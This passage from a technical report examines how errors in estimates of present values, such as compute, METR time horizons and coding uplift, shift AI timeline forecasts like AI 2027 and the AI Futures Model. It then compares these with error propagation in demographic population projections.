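Local authorities put the AI computing power of the whole zone, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, at 146,000 petaflops, according to ABC Color. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, the zone has about 148,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's site accounts for a little over half. If it refers to 8-bit numbers, the zone has only about 74,000, fewer than Epoch found at Huawei's site alone. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, unless the official figure leaves out Huawei's newest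 building or Epoch's estimate is too high.

Comparisons between sites rely on uncertain figures for both. Xataka puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. But Epoch AI now estimates Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would make Horinger about 5% of its size.

When the AI Futures Project checked the predictions in *AI 2027* against events, it did not grade the one for the largest Chinese company's computing power, because it had too little data on the present value. It still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's computing power. ChinaTalk's central estimate is 14% of Epoch's 20 million, and its interval runs from 9% to 24% of that total.

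### How an error moves the forecast date

If the starting level is wrong by a factor of k and computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the forecast date is wrong by

ln(k) / ln(g) years.

This is the earlier rule, D × log₂(k), written with an annual growth factor instead of a doubling time. The table uses Epoch's annual growth factors of 5 for training compute and 2.5 for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate.

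| Error in the starting level | Training compute (5× a year) | Installed chips (2.5× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 3 months | 5 months |
| Factor of 3 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Factor of 10 | 17 months | 30 months |
| Factor of 31 | 26 months | 45 months |

The growth rate for training compute has a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. This range makes little difference to the effect of a tenfold error in the starting value, which moves the forecast date by 20 months if compute grows 4 times a year and by 15 months if it grows 6 times a year.

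A slowdown in the growth of training compute would matter more. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only while companies keep increasing the share of their chips they devote to each run or the length of the run. If its growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, any error in the estimate of today's level would shift the forecast date about 75% further. Huawei's output is growing even more slowly. Epoch estimates that it will rise from 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026, or about 1.7-fold. At that rate, the fourfold disagreement about Huawei's chip count equals 2.7 years of growth.

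These shifts apply when the threshold is a fixed number of operations. A forecast of when training runs will be 100 times as large as today's depends only on growth, not on today's level.

### Effective compute

Training compute alone is a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding methods that achieve more with the same number of operations. Forecasters allow for this with *effective compute*:

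effective compute = training compute × factor for improved methods.

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁶ operations to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 10²⁵. The new method is then 10 times as efficient on that test, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations with it has an effective compute of 10²⁶. On another test, the old method might need only 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match the new one, and the same run would have an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵. Effective compute therefore has no definite value until the forecaster chooses a measure of capability, and any errors in that measure carry over to the estimate.

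The AI Futures Project gave this as one reason for displaying the ECI by default in its forecasting tool instead of effective compute. It also increasingly doubts that one figure for training compute can determine capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more of the recent improvement comes from techniques applied after a system's initial training, including using more computing power to produce answers. A factor that multiplies training compute may count some of this extra computing power as better methods.

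Public data do little to narrow the estimate of the factor. Estimating it on METR's time horizon requires systems with both a known training compute and a measured time horizon, and Costa found only seven. Costa warns that a line through those seven points, even if it looks smooth, can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better data or more computing power at the time of use.

Uncertainty about the yearly improvement also compounds. If methods improved by a factor of 2 to 4 each year, for example, the total factor after three years would be between 8 and 64. A forecaster can set today's factor to 1 by measuring everything in terms of present methods. But the threshold must then be in the same terms, and converting one from an older study reintroduces the uncertainty.

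### How newer data changed Davidson's forecast

The researcher Tom Davidson built a model of AI takeoff that depends heavily on effective compute. He based the amount needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all human cognitive work, on estimates of the computation needed to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra had used that approach in a 2020 report with a median forecast of 2050. Davidson added the effect of AI on its own development. His model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more tasks.

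With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and methods have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With the newer data, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

An error in the starting level could hardly have caused a change of that size. Even if effective compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the starting level would have to be about 600 times too low to delay the forecast by seven years. The AI Futures Project does not separate the causes, but most of the change probably came from faster growth. The model amplifies the effect of faster growth because earlier automation speeds up later progress.

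## How probabilistic AI forecasts take in an uncertain present

AI forecasters have treated an uncertain starting value in four ways. Some fix it at one number, some draw it at random in each run of a simulation, some estimate it together with the trend, and some average several forecasts that start from different quantities.

### Fixing the starting value or drawing it at random

Most simple forecasts fix the starting value. In the early-2026 example, a forecaster who sets the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at exactly 12 hours and varies only the doubling time expects month-long tasks in 14 to 19 months. The calculation doesn't use METR's interval for the system, so the forecast range would be the same however wide that interval was.

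A Monte Carlo simulation can include uncertainty about the starting values. A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges the forecaster has chosen, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast. If both intervals in the example come from distributions that are roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, drawing the time horizon as well as the doubling time widens the 95% range to about 8 to 25 months.

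If the simulation draws each input separately, it can combine values that don't fit together. One run might pair a time horizon of 66 hours with a doubling time of 5.1 months. Projecting that run backwards gives the best systems of February 2024 a time horizon of about 2.5 hours, but METR measured less than 4 minutes for both 2023 versions of GPT-4 that it retested. Unless the forecaster checks runs against past data, this run counts as much as one that fits the data.

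### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast*, published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, uses simulations to predict when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's time horizons and extends their growth until they reach a length that the forecasters judged sufficient. It also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Before that speedup is applied, the time horizon doubles at a steady pace in some runs, while in others each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

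The blogger titotal objected, among other things, that the accelerating runs barely respond to their starting value. The reason is arithmetic. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less, then even an infinite number of doublings takes only

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × D months.

If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting level. A threshold ten doublings away is reached in 33 months. If the true starting level is about a thousand times lower, the threshold is twenty doublings away and is reached in 44 months. The error therefore delays the threshold by 11 months, compared with 50 months if every doubling took 5 months. A forecast like this looks robust to errors about the present only because the forecaster has assumed that growth keeps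 accelerating.

In their reply, the forecasters agreed that the 10% rule was crude and led to extremely short doubling times late in a run. They said that ideally acceleration would have some chance of beginning after any doubling, not only at the start. They still defended giving acceleration a substantial probability, and they thought, based on a rough test, that varying the 10% made little difference. They also accepted that "exponential" was a confusing name for the other runs, in which growth still sped up once AI began to help with research. They awarded titotal $500 for finding errors but disagreed that the model was too complicated.

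The forecasters later found a fault in how the model interpolated between present and future speedups. According to AI Futures Project, the model assumed that a system halfway to a superhuman coder, measured by the logarithm of effective compute, would also be halfway there in the logarithm of its research speedup. If the speedup rises from 1.1 now to 10 at the end, this assumption gives a halfway value of 3.3. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially instead, from 0.1 to 9, the halfway value is only about 1.9. The newer AI Futures Model gives lower intermediate speedups than the old one. A programming bug caused about half of that difference, and the old interpolation method caused the rest.

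With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new model's December 2025 forecast was December 2031, about five years later. Revised inputs, mostly about how time horizons grow, explain only about one year of the difference. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff explains another, and changes in how the model represents AI research explain the remaining three. Random draws from the old inputs could not have covered this error, because every run used the same faulty structure.

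### Estimating the level and the trend together

The reanalysis that supplied the 4.3-month doubling time, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, is by Jonas Moss. METR estimates a time horizon for each system and then fits a line through the results. Moss fits everything at once, using a method that exam designers have relied on since the 1960s:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b).

Here p is the chance that a system completes a task, θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Moss assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, plus a random term for each task, and that ability follows a curve over release dates.

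The fit is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called the prior, and uses the test results to narrow those ranges. The outcome, called the posterior, is a large collection of combinations of values that fit the data. Each pairs a present level with a growth rate, so Moss doesn't have to guess how their errors are correlated. A combination like the one that put early-2024 systems at 2.5 hours would get almost no weight.

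Moss tried four curves for ability. A straight line means the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, a quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them.

Suppose a straight line and an accelerating curve meet at the start and end of two years of data, and the curve is half a doubling below the line in the middle. Few measurements are precise enough to reveal that gap, since METR's intervals usually extend by a factor of two either way. Two years after the data end, however, the curve is 4 doublings above the line, and after four years it is 12 above. Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information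 about it.

| Curve | Month-long tasks, 50% success | 125-year tasks, 50% success | Delay from the stricter 80% definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | 20 months |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 12 to 14 months |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | 10 to 11 months |

The saturating curve is missing because it almost never reaches either length.

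The last column compares two definitions of an 80% time horizon. Moss's "typical" definition requires 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" definition requires 80% success on a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose a system has a 98% chance of success on an easy task, 80% on an average one and 25% on a hard one. Its typical success rate is 80%, but its average over the three is only 68%, so it averages 80% only on shorter tasks. At 50% success, the easy and hard tasks balance, so the two definitions give the same horizon.

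The stricter definition lowers the estimates by a factor of ten or more, but Moss says this moves forecasts by no more than about a year. The reason is that it lowers every system's time horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rate. The table supports Moss's estimate for the two accelerating curves, but the delay on the straight line is longer.

Moss's lower level is disputed. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% time horizon is about 110 minutes by the typical definition and 5 minutes by the marginal one, while METR's is 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition, so Moss's marginal figure should be similar to theirs. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% figures about twice METR's. They suspected that Moss had counted the noise in experts' time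 estimates as real variation in difficulty. Two careful joint fits of much the same data can therefore differ more than tenfold in their starting value, which equals over 14 months of growth at Moss's doubling time.

Lacking the raw data, Moss also treats the human completion times as exact and warns that this makes all the intervals too narrow. The intervals from a joint fit reflect only the errors included in the model.

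### A projection from Epoch's ability scale

In October 2025, Ho and colleagues used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to project AI capability three years ahead. The fit doesn't use dates, so they estimated the trend afterwards from the systems that were the best available at release. They estimated growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored about 2.65, and they projected a score of around 4.4 by October 2028.

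To express this in human time, they fitted a conversion to METR's results:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58).

The projected time horizon is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A score of 4.4 converts to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours, so the published weeks are probably calendar weeks. Reading them as working weeks would understate the forecast by two doublings.

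The top of the interval is 11.5 times the bottom. Over three years, the uncertainty in the growth rate adds up to 3 × 0.22, or 0.66 units, which the formula converts into a factor of 11.4, so the interval seems to include almost nothing except error in the growth rate. An error of 0.2 units in the present ability, about the spread among the ten best systems at the time, would double or halve the result. The conversion is also uncertain, since it matched METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85. Ho and colleagues therefore treated the starting ability much like a fixed number in their forecast in weeks, although they had estimated it with some care.

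### How the AI Futures Model fits the present

The AI Futures Model's forecasters give ranges for its main inputs. In each run, the computer draws values at random from these ranges and adjusts other parts of the model to match the chosen present values.

The link between effective compute and the ECI is the simplest case. The forecasters assume that the index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. They set the line's slope and intercept using two values as of August 2026, a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year.

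Fitting a model to present growth can go wrong when AI already contributes to that growth. Until August, the AI Futures Project matched the observed growth in capability with the growth that effective compute would have had if only people did the research. Suppose time horizons double three times a year while effective compute grows tenfold, or by 1 unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and that it would have grown by only 0.8 units without AI's help. The old method would conclude that a doubling takes 0.27 units of growth instead of 0.33. The simulation would then grow by the full 1 unit a year, counting AI's help twice, and produce 3.75 doublings, or one every 3.2 months instead of every 4. The project corrected this because the error was growing as AI did more of the research.

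It is harder to decide what level on a measure of AI progress corresponds to an Automated Coder. The original version extrapolated the time horizon to the length that the forecasters thought an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives to the time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

The uplift version uses a part of the model that combines the work of people and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour. Three things about that part are unknown:

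- the coding uplift today
- how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, which determines whether AI takes them over gradually or nearly all at once
- the capability at which AI can do all of them

With time horizons or revenue, forecasters extrapolate the trend to find the capability AI needs. With uplift, they specify how fast uplift is growing now, which determines the capability needed. The model then calculates when AI will reach it.

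### The uplift formula

A simpler calculation with three inputs gives similar results. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of a programmer's speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

months = D × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time D of 5 months and a target of 20. The added speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table changes only the present uplift.

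| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Wait after allowing for the figure's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's experiment, newcomers | 44 months | 35 months |
| 1.2 | METR's experiment, returning developers | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's private estimate | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's April poll | 13 months | 9 months |

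Small errors in an uplift near 1 matter so much because the formula uses only the excess over 1. Few experiments could distinguish an uplift of 1.04 from one of 1.08, but the excess is twice as large at 1.08 and the wait is 5 months shorter. If the estimate were 4, the true uplift would have to be 7 to shorten the wait by the same amount.

At an uplift of exactly 1 the wait is infinite, and below 1 the formula has no answer. METR's interval for the returning developers runs from about 0.92 to 1.61, so a forecaster who draws from it has to throw out some of the draws. Drawing the excess over 1 from a range of positive numbers avoids this, but it assumes that AI helps at least a little, which the experiment alone did not establish.

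The figures also describe different months. To compare them, a forecaster must move each one forward to the same date or, equivalently, subtract its age from the wait. The last column counts from mid-August 2026 and dates METR's experiment to mid-November 2025. The result for the returning developers then agrees with Greenblatt's estimate, so the gap between 1.2 and 1.7 could be nine months of growth. Adjusting the dates still leaves the other figures far apart, because some measure speed and others value, as the earlier comparison of uplift estimates showed.

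The target matters much less. Replacing 20 with 32, the full model's median uplift for an Automated Coder, adds less than 4 months to the forecast. The forecasters chose 20 because AI can be useful even if it does coding tasks less efficiently than people, and the model doesn't account for this.

The doubling time is harder to estimate. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, seven months later, 4 with Mythos Preview. The excess over 1 rose twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 2 months. Because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend, the forecasters dated it to when the trend would have reached the same capability. That lengthened the period between the two models to about a year and the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised the doubling time to 5 months in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. With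 a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait from an uplift of 2 would be 15 months instead of 21.

The 1.25 is also close to 1, so an error in it changes the growth rate too. If the true value was 1.5, the excess over 1 doubled about every 5 months, and if it was 1.1, about every 2.5 months. The first survey gave a median for 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second gave a geometric mean for a larger group, so some of the rise may come from the change in respondents.

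The forecasters assume that constant exaggeration by staff leaves the doubling time unchanged, but this holds only if staff exaggerate the uplift's excess over 1. If they exaggerate the whole uplift by, say, 20%, the true figures are 1.04 and 3.3, and the excess grew much faster than reported. A constant bias could therefore make the estimated starting level too high and the growth rate too low, and the two errors would partly cancel.

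### Whether three methods are independent support

The full model runs each of the three methods separately, then combines them as a weighted mixture, taking a share of its simulated dates from each. The resulting spread of dates is about as wide as a single method's when the methods agree, and wider when they disagree.

All three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence than the model showed. If each method had a standard error of 12 months and the errors were independent, the average of the three would have a standard error of 7 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, it would be 11 months, only slightly better than using one method.

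The three methods' errors are probably closely correlated, because all three use the same projection of effective compute, based on computing-power and staffing figures that the Project had not updated since December. Revenue in the model depends on capability, so if the assumed growth in capability is wrong, the dates from revenue and time horizons shift together. The same people also chose the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured ones that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before he set the uplift inputs.

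The thresholds for an Automated Coder are very uncertain. In December, Kokotajlo asked whether it needed an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years. The revenue at which a company would have an Automated Coder is also a guess. The methods are still useful together because their uncertainty comes from different sources.

| Method | Effect of the starting value | Effect of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
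| Coding uplift | 20 months, for 1.2 to 4 | 4 months, for 20 to 32 |
| Time horizon | 16 months, for 5 to 66 hours | 44 months, for 1 month to 100 years |
| Revenue | Small, since companies know their revenue | 15 months, for a tenfold range |

The revenue row assumes sixfold growth a year, the middle of the forecasters' range of fivefold to sevenfold. They chose a rate below Anthropic's recent tenfold growth because they expected that growth to slow.

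The three forecasters used the same model with different inputs, and their final dates for the Automated Coder differed widely. Their forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
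| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Uncertainty about present uplift can't explain the most distant dates. Even if uplift is now only 1.04, its excess over 1 would have to double as slowly as once every five years to delay the Automated Coder until 2070. Dates that late need much slower growth or an obstacle that the model leaves out. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Those figures seemed too confident, so Halstead used judgement to lower them to 60% and 80% to allow for obstacles the model left out.

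### When forecasters revise the past

Forecasters can revise a starting value after the forecast period has begun. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the Project put it at 70 to 90%. Progress in uplift looked much slower than on the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the uplift AI was already providing when the scenario began.

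A lower starting value can make growth look slower than it is. Suppose excess uplift in a scenario starts at 0.2 and doubles every six months, reaching 1.6 after a year and a half. In reality it starts at 0.1 and doubles just as fast, so it reaches 0.8 in the same time. The scenario reached 0.8 after a year, so reality appears to be moving at 67% of the scenario's pace, although the growth rates are identical. The Project says the revision to the starting value reflects a real way in which events are behind the scenario, but makes "pace" a less natural description.

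Kokotajlo used the pace as further evidence for the forecast. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 at 60%. But if part of the shortfall comes from the starting level, the remaining delay should stay constant, at six months in the example, instead of growing with time.

### Starting error against the shape of the trend

In the time-horizon version of the model, the shape of the trend can matter far more than the starting value. One input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this input alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Moving from one end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 to the other shifts a forecast by 16 months. The comparison is not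 exact, because the 2028 to 2049 range comes from trying different settings and is not a 95% interval, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

The effect also depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, replacing acceleration with steady growth delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping growth steady but using the recent doubling time of about four months moved the date up to 2030. A better estimate of present growth can therefore offset much of the effect of assuming a different growth curve.

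The starting value sometimes matters more than the choice of curve because the forecast milestone is near. In Moss's results, switching between the straight line and the quadratic curve moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by 10 months, less than METR's interval for Opus 4.6 moves it. The same switch moves the date for 125-year tasks by 31 months.

A good argument for using uplift is that it makes the forecast much less sensitive to the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo's uplift target is only 4.2 doublings away, so if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18. Going from Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon of 70 minutes to 125 years takes almost 18 doublings, and the same acceleration would cut the wait from 76 months to 36. However, by changing to uplift, the forecasters now depend on a starting value that nobody has measured well.

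METR's simpler model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and works directly from speedups. Its author suspected that data on uplift would narrow the forecast much more than data on time horizons. One reader doubted this and thought the simpler model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. The author replied that past values of uplift also limit the possible shapes of the automation curve. In the simplified version, uplift is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the share of work that AI has automated, so an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 means 37.5% automation. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, its logit rose by at least 0.88 that year. At that pace, automation reaches 99% in late 2031, which makes dates around 2049 unlikely.

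The argument holds only if both estimates are about right. If the share was already 30% at the start of 2025, the logit rose by just 0.34, and at that rate 99% automation would take another 15 years. Two uncertain estimates a year apart are a weak basis for ruling out a slow trend, so better records of past uplift would help as much as a better figure for today.

### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Agreement among the three methods had not protected against this error because all three relied on the same model of how AI speeds up research.

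The forecasters kept the model and its input ranges but discarded every simulated run that did not match the new speedup. This filtering is a simple form of joint estimation because selecting whole runs changes the present level, the growth rate and the future path together. They used it to forecast the date of a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. The median date in the remaining runs was February 2027.

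Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later. Most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the added requirement removed many of them. An earlier value narrows the range of growth rates that a single present value allows.

Filtering on a single number treats it as exact, but METR's range for the total acceleration implies a speedup due to AI of about 1.2 to 2.6. A fuller treatment would keep all the runs and weight them by how well they explain METR's evidence. If that evidence is ten times as likely under a speedup of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, an initial probability of 4% for the larger speedup rises to 29%, whereas filtering would raise it to 100%. Reaching 50% would require evidence 24 times as likely. The runs that survive filtering also come from the edge of the model's distribution,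 where its assumptions had the least support. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

Their other calculations do not depend on the filter. Extrapolating the recent growth of AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027. Fitting an exponential trend to staff-reported speedups gave mid-2028. Another method, based on how much extra speedup each ECI point brings, gave December 2027 if the staff reports were accurate, but July 2027 if AI had provided no meaningful speedup a year before. The lower past value gave an earlier date because it meant that all the observed speedup had happened within a year.

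The new forecasts put the likely arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters now gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Zvi agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also questioned why a few points on Anthropic's capability chart had changed the forecasts so much, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster progress for months.

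## How population forecasters carry an error in the starting population forward

Demographers have long had to project from population counts that turn out to be wrong. They call the starting count the *jump-off population*, and later censuses often show how far off it was. An error in this count can stay the same, grow or disappear over the projection, depending on which age groups the count missed.

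### The cohort-component method

Most official projections use the *cohort-component method*. The forecaster divides the population by age and sex and moves each group, or cohort, forward one or more years at a time. At each step, survival rates determine how many people in each group remain, birth rates determine how many babies women of each age have, and migration rates determine how many people move in or out.

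Alho (1992), in *The Contribution of Different Sources of Error*, writes one step for the female population as

V(t+1) = R(t) × V(t).

V(t) lists the number of women and girls of each age in year t. The matrix R(t) is a table of rates, with birth rates in its top row and the chances of surviving from one age to the next just below its diagonal. A forecaster can include migration by adjusting the survival rates. To forecast many years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the jump-off population V(0) by one matrix after another, so any error in V(0) passes through all of them.

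Suppose a country has 100,000 girls and women in each of three age groups, and one step is 15 years. During a step, each girl aged 0–14 at the start has 0.4 daughters on average, and each woman aged 15–29 has 0.6. Nobody dies or migrates, and the example leaves out women over 44. The matrix is then:

| | From ages 0–14 | From ages 15–29 | From ages 30–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ages 0–14 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
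| To ages 15–29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To ages 30–44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row gives 0.4 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 100,000 = 100,000 new girls, and the other rows move the existing groups up. The true population therefore never changes.

If the census misses 3% of every group, each group starts at 97,000 and stays there, so the forecast is 3% too low at every date. The error would stay at 3% with any other birth and survival rates, because multiplying by the matrix preserves a factor that all the groups share.

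Now suppose that the census counts every adult but misses 9% of children. The total is again 3% too low at the start, but the error doesn't stay at 3%.

| Years ahead | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–29 | Ages 30–44 | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | −3.0% |
| 15 | 96,400 | 91,000 | 100,000 | −4.2% |
| 30 | 93,200 | 96,400 | 91,000 | −6.5% |
| 45 | 95,100 | 93,200 | 96,400 | −5.1% |
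| 60 | 93,900 | 95,100 | 93,200 | −5.9% |

The girls the census missed grow up and have children, so the forecast also has too few births. The error eventually settles at 5.6%. If the census had instead missed 9% of the oldest group, the error would disappear after one step, because those women have no more daughters and the example doesn't include women past 45. A forecaster who knows only that a count is 3% too low can't tell whether the error will persist or disappear.

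In the example, the forecaster knows the true birth rates. In practice, demographers often calculate a birth rate by dividing registered births by counted women. If the count misses 3% of women at every childbearing age but every birth is registered, the calculated rates are about 3% too high. The two errors cancel, so the forecast number of births is right at first.

### Separating the count from future rates

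In 1985, Juha Alho and Bruce Spencer separated error in the starting (jump-off) population from error in future birth, death and migration rates. They carried both errors through the projection matrix to calculate prediction intervals for the US population. Alho's 1992 report uses the same approach to compare the sources of error.

The calculation works with logarithms, which turn the repeated multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, their variances add too. For women already alive at the start, the variance of the relative error after t years is

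variance = J² + M² × t + Q² × (1² + 2² + … + t²).

J is the standard deviation of the error in the count, which Alho and Spencer assumed to be the same percentage at every age. M is the standard deviation of the migration error, which is independent from year to year. Q is the standard deviation of the yearly change in the error in survival rates. Each change persists in every later year, and the term containing Q eventually grows with the cube of time.

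Alho and Spencer set J at 0.325%, based on uncertainty about illegal immigration in the 1980 census. That gives a 95% interval of about 0.65% on either side of the count. Alho combined this J with an M of 0.1% and a Q of 0.01%. Together, the three values give the following shares of the variance.

| Years ahead | Count | Migration | Survival | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% | under 1% | 0.34% |
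| 10 | 43% | 41% | 16% | 0.49% |
| 20 | 18% | 34% | 48% | 0.77% |
| 30 | 8% | 22% | 70% | 1.16% |

The error in the count never shrinks, and its share of the total error falls only because the other errors grow. How soon they exceed it depends on age. For people over 70, Alho suggests a Q up to ten times as large, and the survival term would then exceed the count term in the third year.

The error in the starting count hardly matters for births, even at the start. Alho put the yearly drift in birth rates at 5 to 10%, so the first-year error from fertility is at least 15 times the error from the count. Errors in forecast births also affect births a generation later, as the missing girls did in the example, because from year 17 some of the mothers in the forecast are themselves forecast births. Ignoring this would make the prediction intervals for births about 18% too narrow by year 32.

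All these figures describe a country with a good census, and they assume that errors in the count are independent of errors in the rates. Where records are poor, the same gaps can distort both.

### When the error in the count changes

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an American expert panel's report on world population forecasts, includes a model of how this happens. The counted population is the true population multiplied by e to the power φ(t), where

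φ(t) = α + βt + ν(t).

The constant α is a relative error that stays the same from year to year. The term βt is a steady change in the error, as happens when census coverage gradually improves. The last term, ν(t), is random error that averages zero.

Forecasters often estimate current growth by comparing two counts. For counts five years apart, the estimated yearly growth rate is

estimated growth = true growth + β + (ν(now) − ν(five years ago)) / 5.

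The constant α drops out, so a census that always misses 3% of the population gives the wrong level but the right growth rate. If the share it misses changes, that change looks like growth.

For example, suppose a census counted 94% of the population ten years ago and a new one counts 97%. The count has grown about 3% more than the population over the decade, or about 0.3 percentage points a year faster. If a forecaster projects the count forward at this growth rate, the forecast starts 3% too low and rises too fast. It matches the true population after about ten years and is more than 6% too high after 30.

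Comparing the forecast with later censuses would not reveal the problem at first. If coverage kept improving at the same pace, the official figures would contain the same false growth as the forecast, so the two would agree. The National Research Council panel shows that β cancels in this way whenever forecasters measure past errors against data with the same drift. In the example, the forecast and the census would stop agreeing after about ten years, when the census reached full coverage.

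Random errors also affect both the level and the growth rate. Suppose each count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1%. The error in a growth rate calculated from two counts five years apart then has a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points a year. Ten years after the latest count, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 3.6%. It would be 3.0% if the errors in the starting level and the growth rate were independent, but the latest count affects both.

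The panel's data on past forecasts contained no information about α or β. The panel set both to zero when calculating its prediction intervals and acknowledged that this understates the uncertainty. The intervals do allow for unpredictable yearly events, such as famines, and for mistaken estimates of current growth. They also allow for gradual departures from the assumed birth, death and migration rates, which add variance in proportion to the cube of the time ahead.

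### How much starting errors have mattered

After about ten years, an error of 0.3 percentage points in the annual growth rate affects a population forecast as much as a uniform 3% error in the starting population. After 30 years, the growth error's effect is three times as large as that of the starting error.

Small and large errors in starting populations are both common. A National Research Council panel compared nine sets of projections, made between 1972 and 1994, with the UN's 1998 estimates. The starting populations were off by 3.3% on average. In most sets, five to eight countries had errors of at least 20%. After Nigeria's 1991 census, demographers cut their estimates of its population by almost 30%.

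Some of the measured error may be disagreement between agencies, because the panel judged both the World Bank's and the UN's projections against UN figures. The starting populations in the Bank's 1983 projections differed by 2.6% on average from those the UN used a year later.

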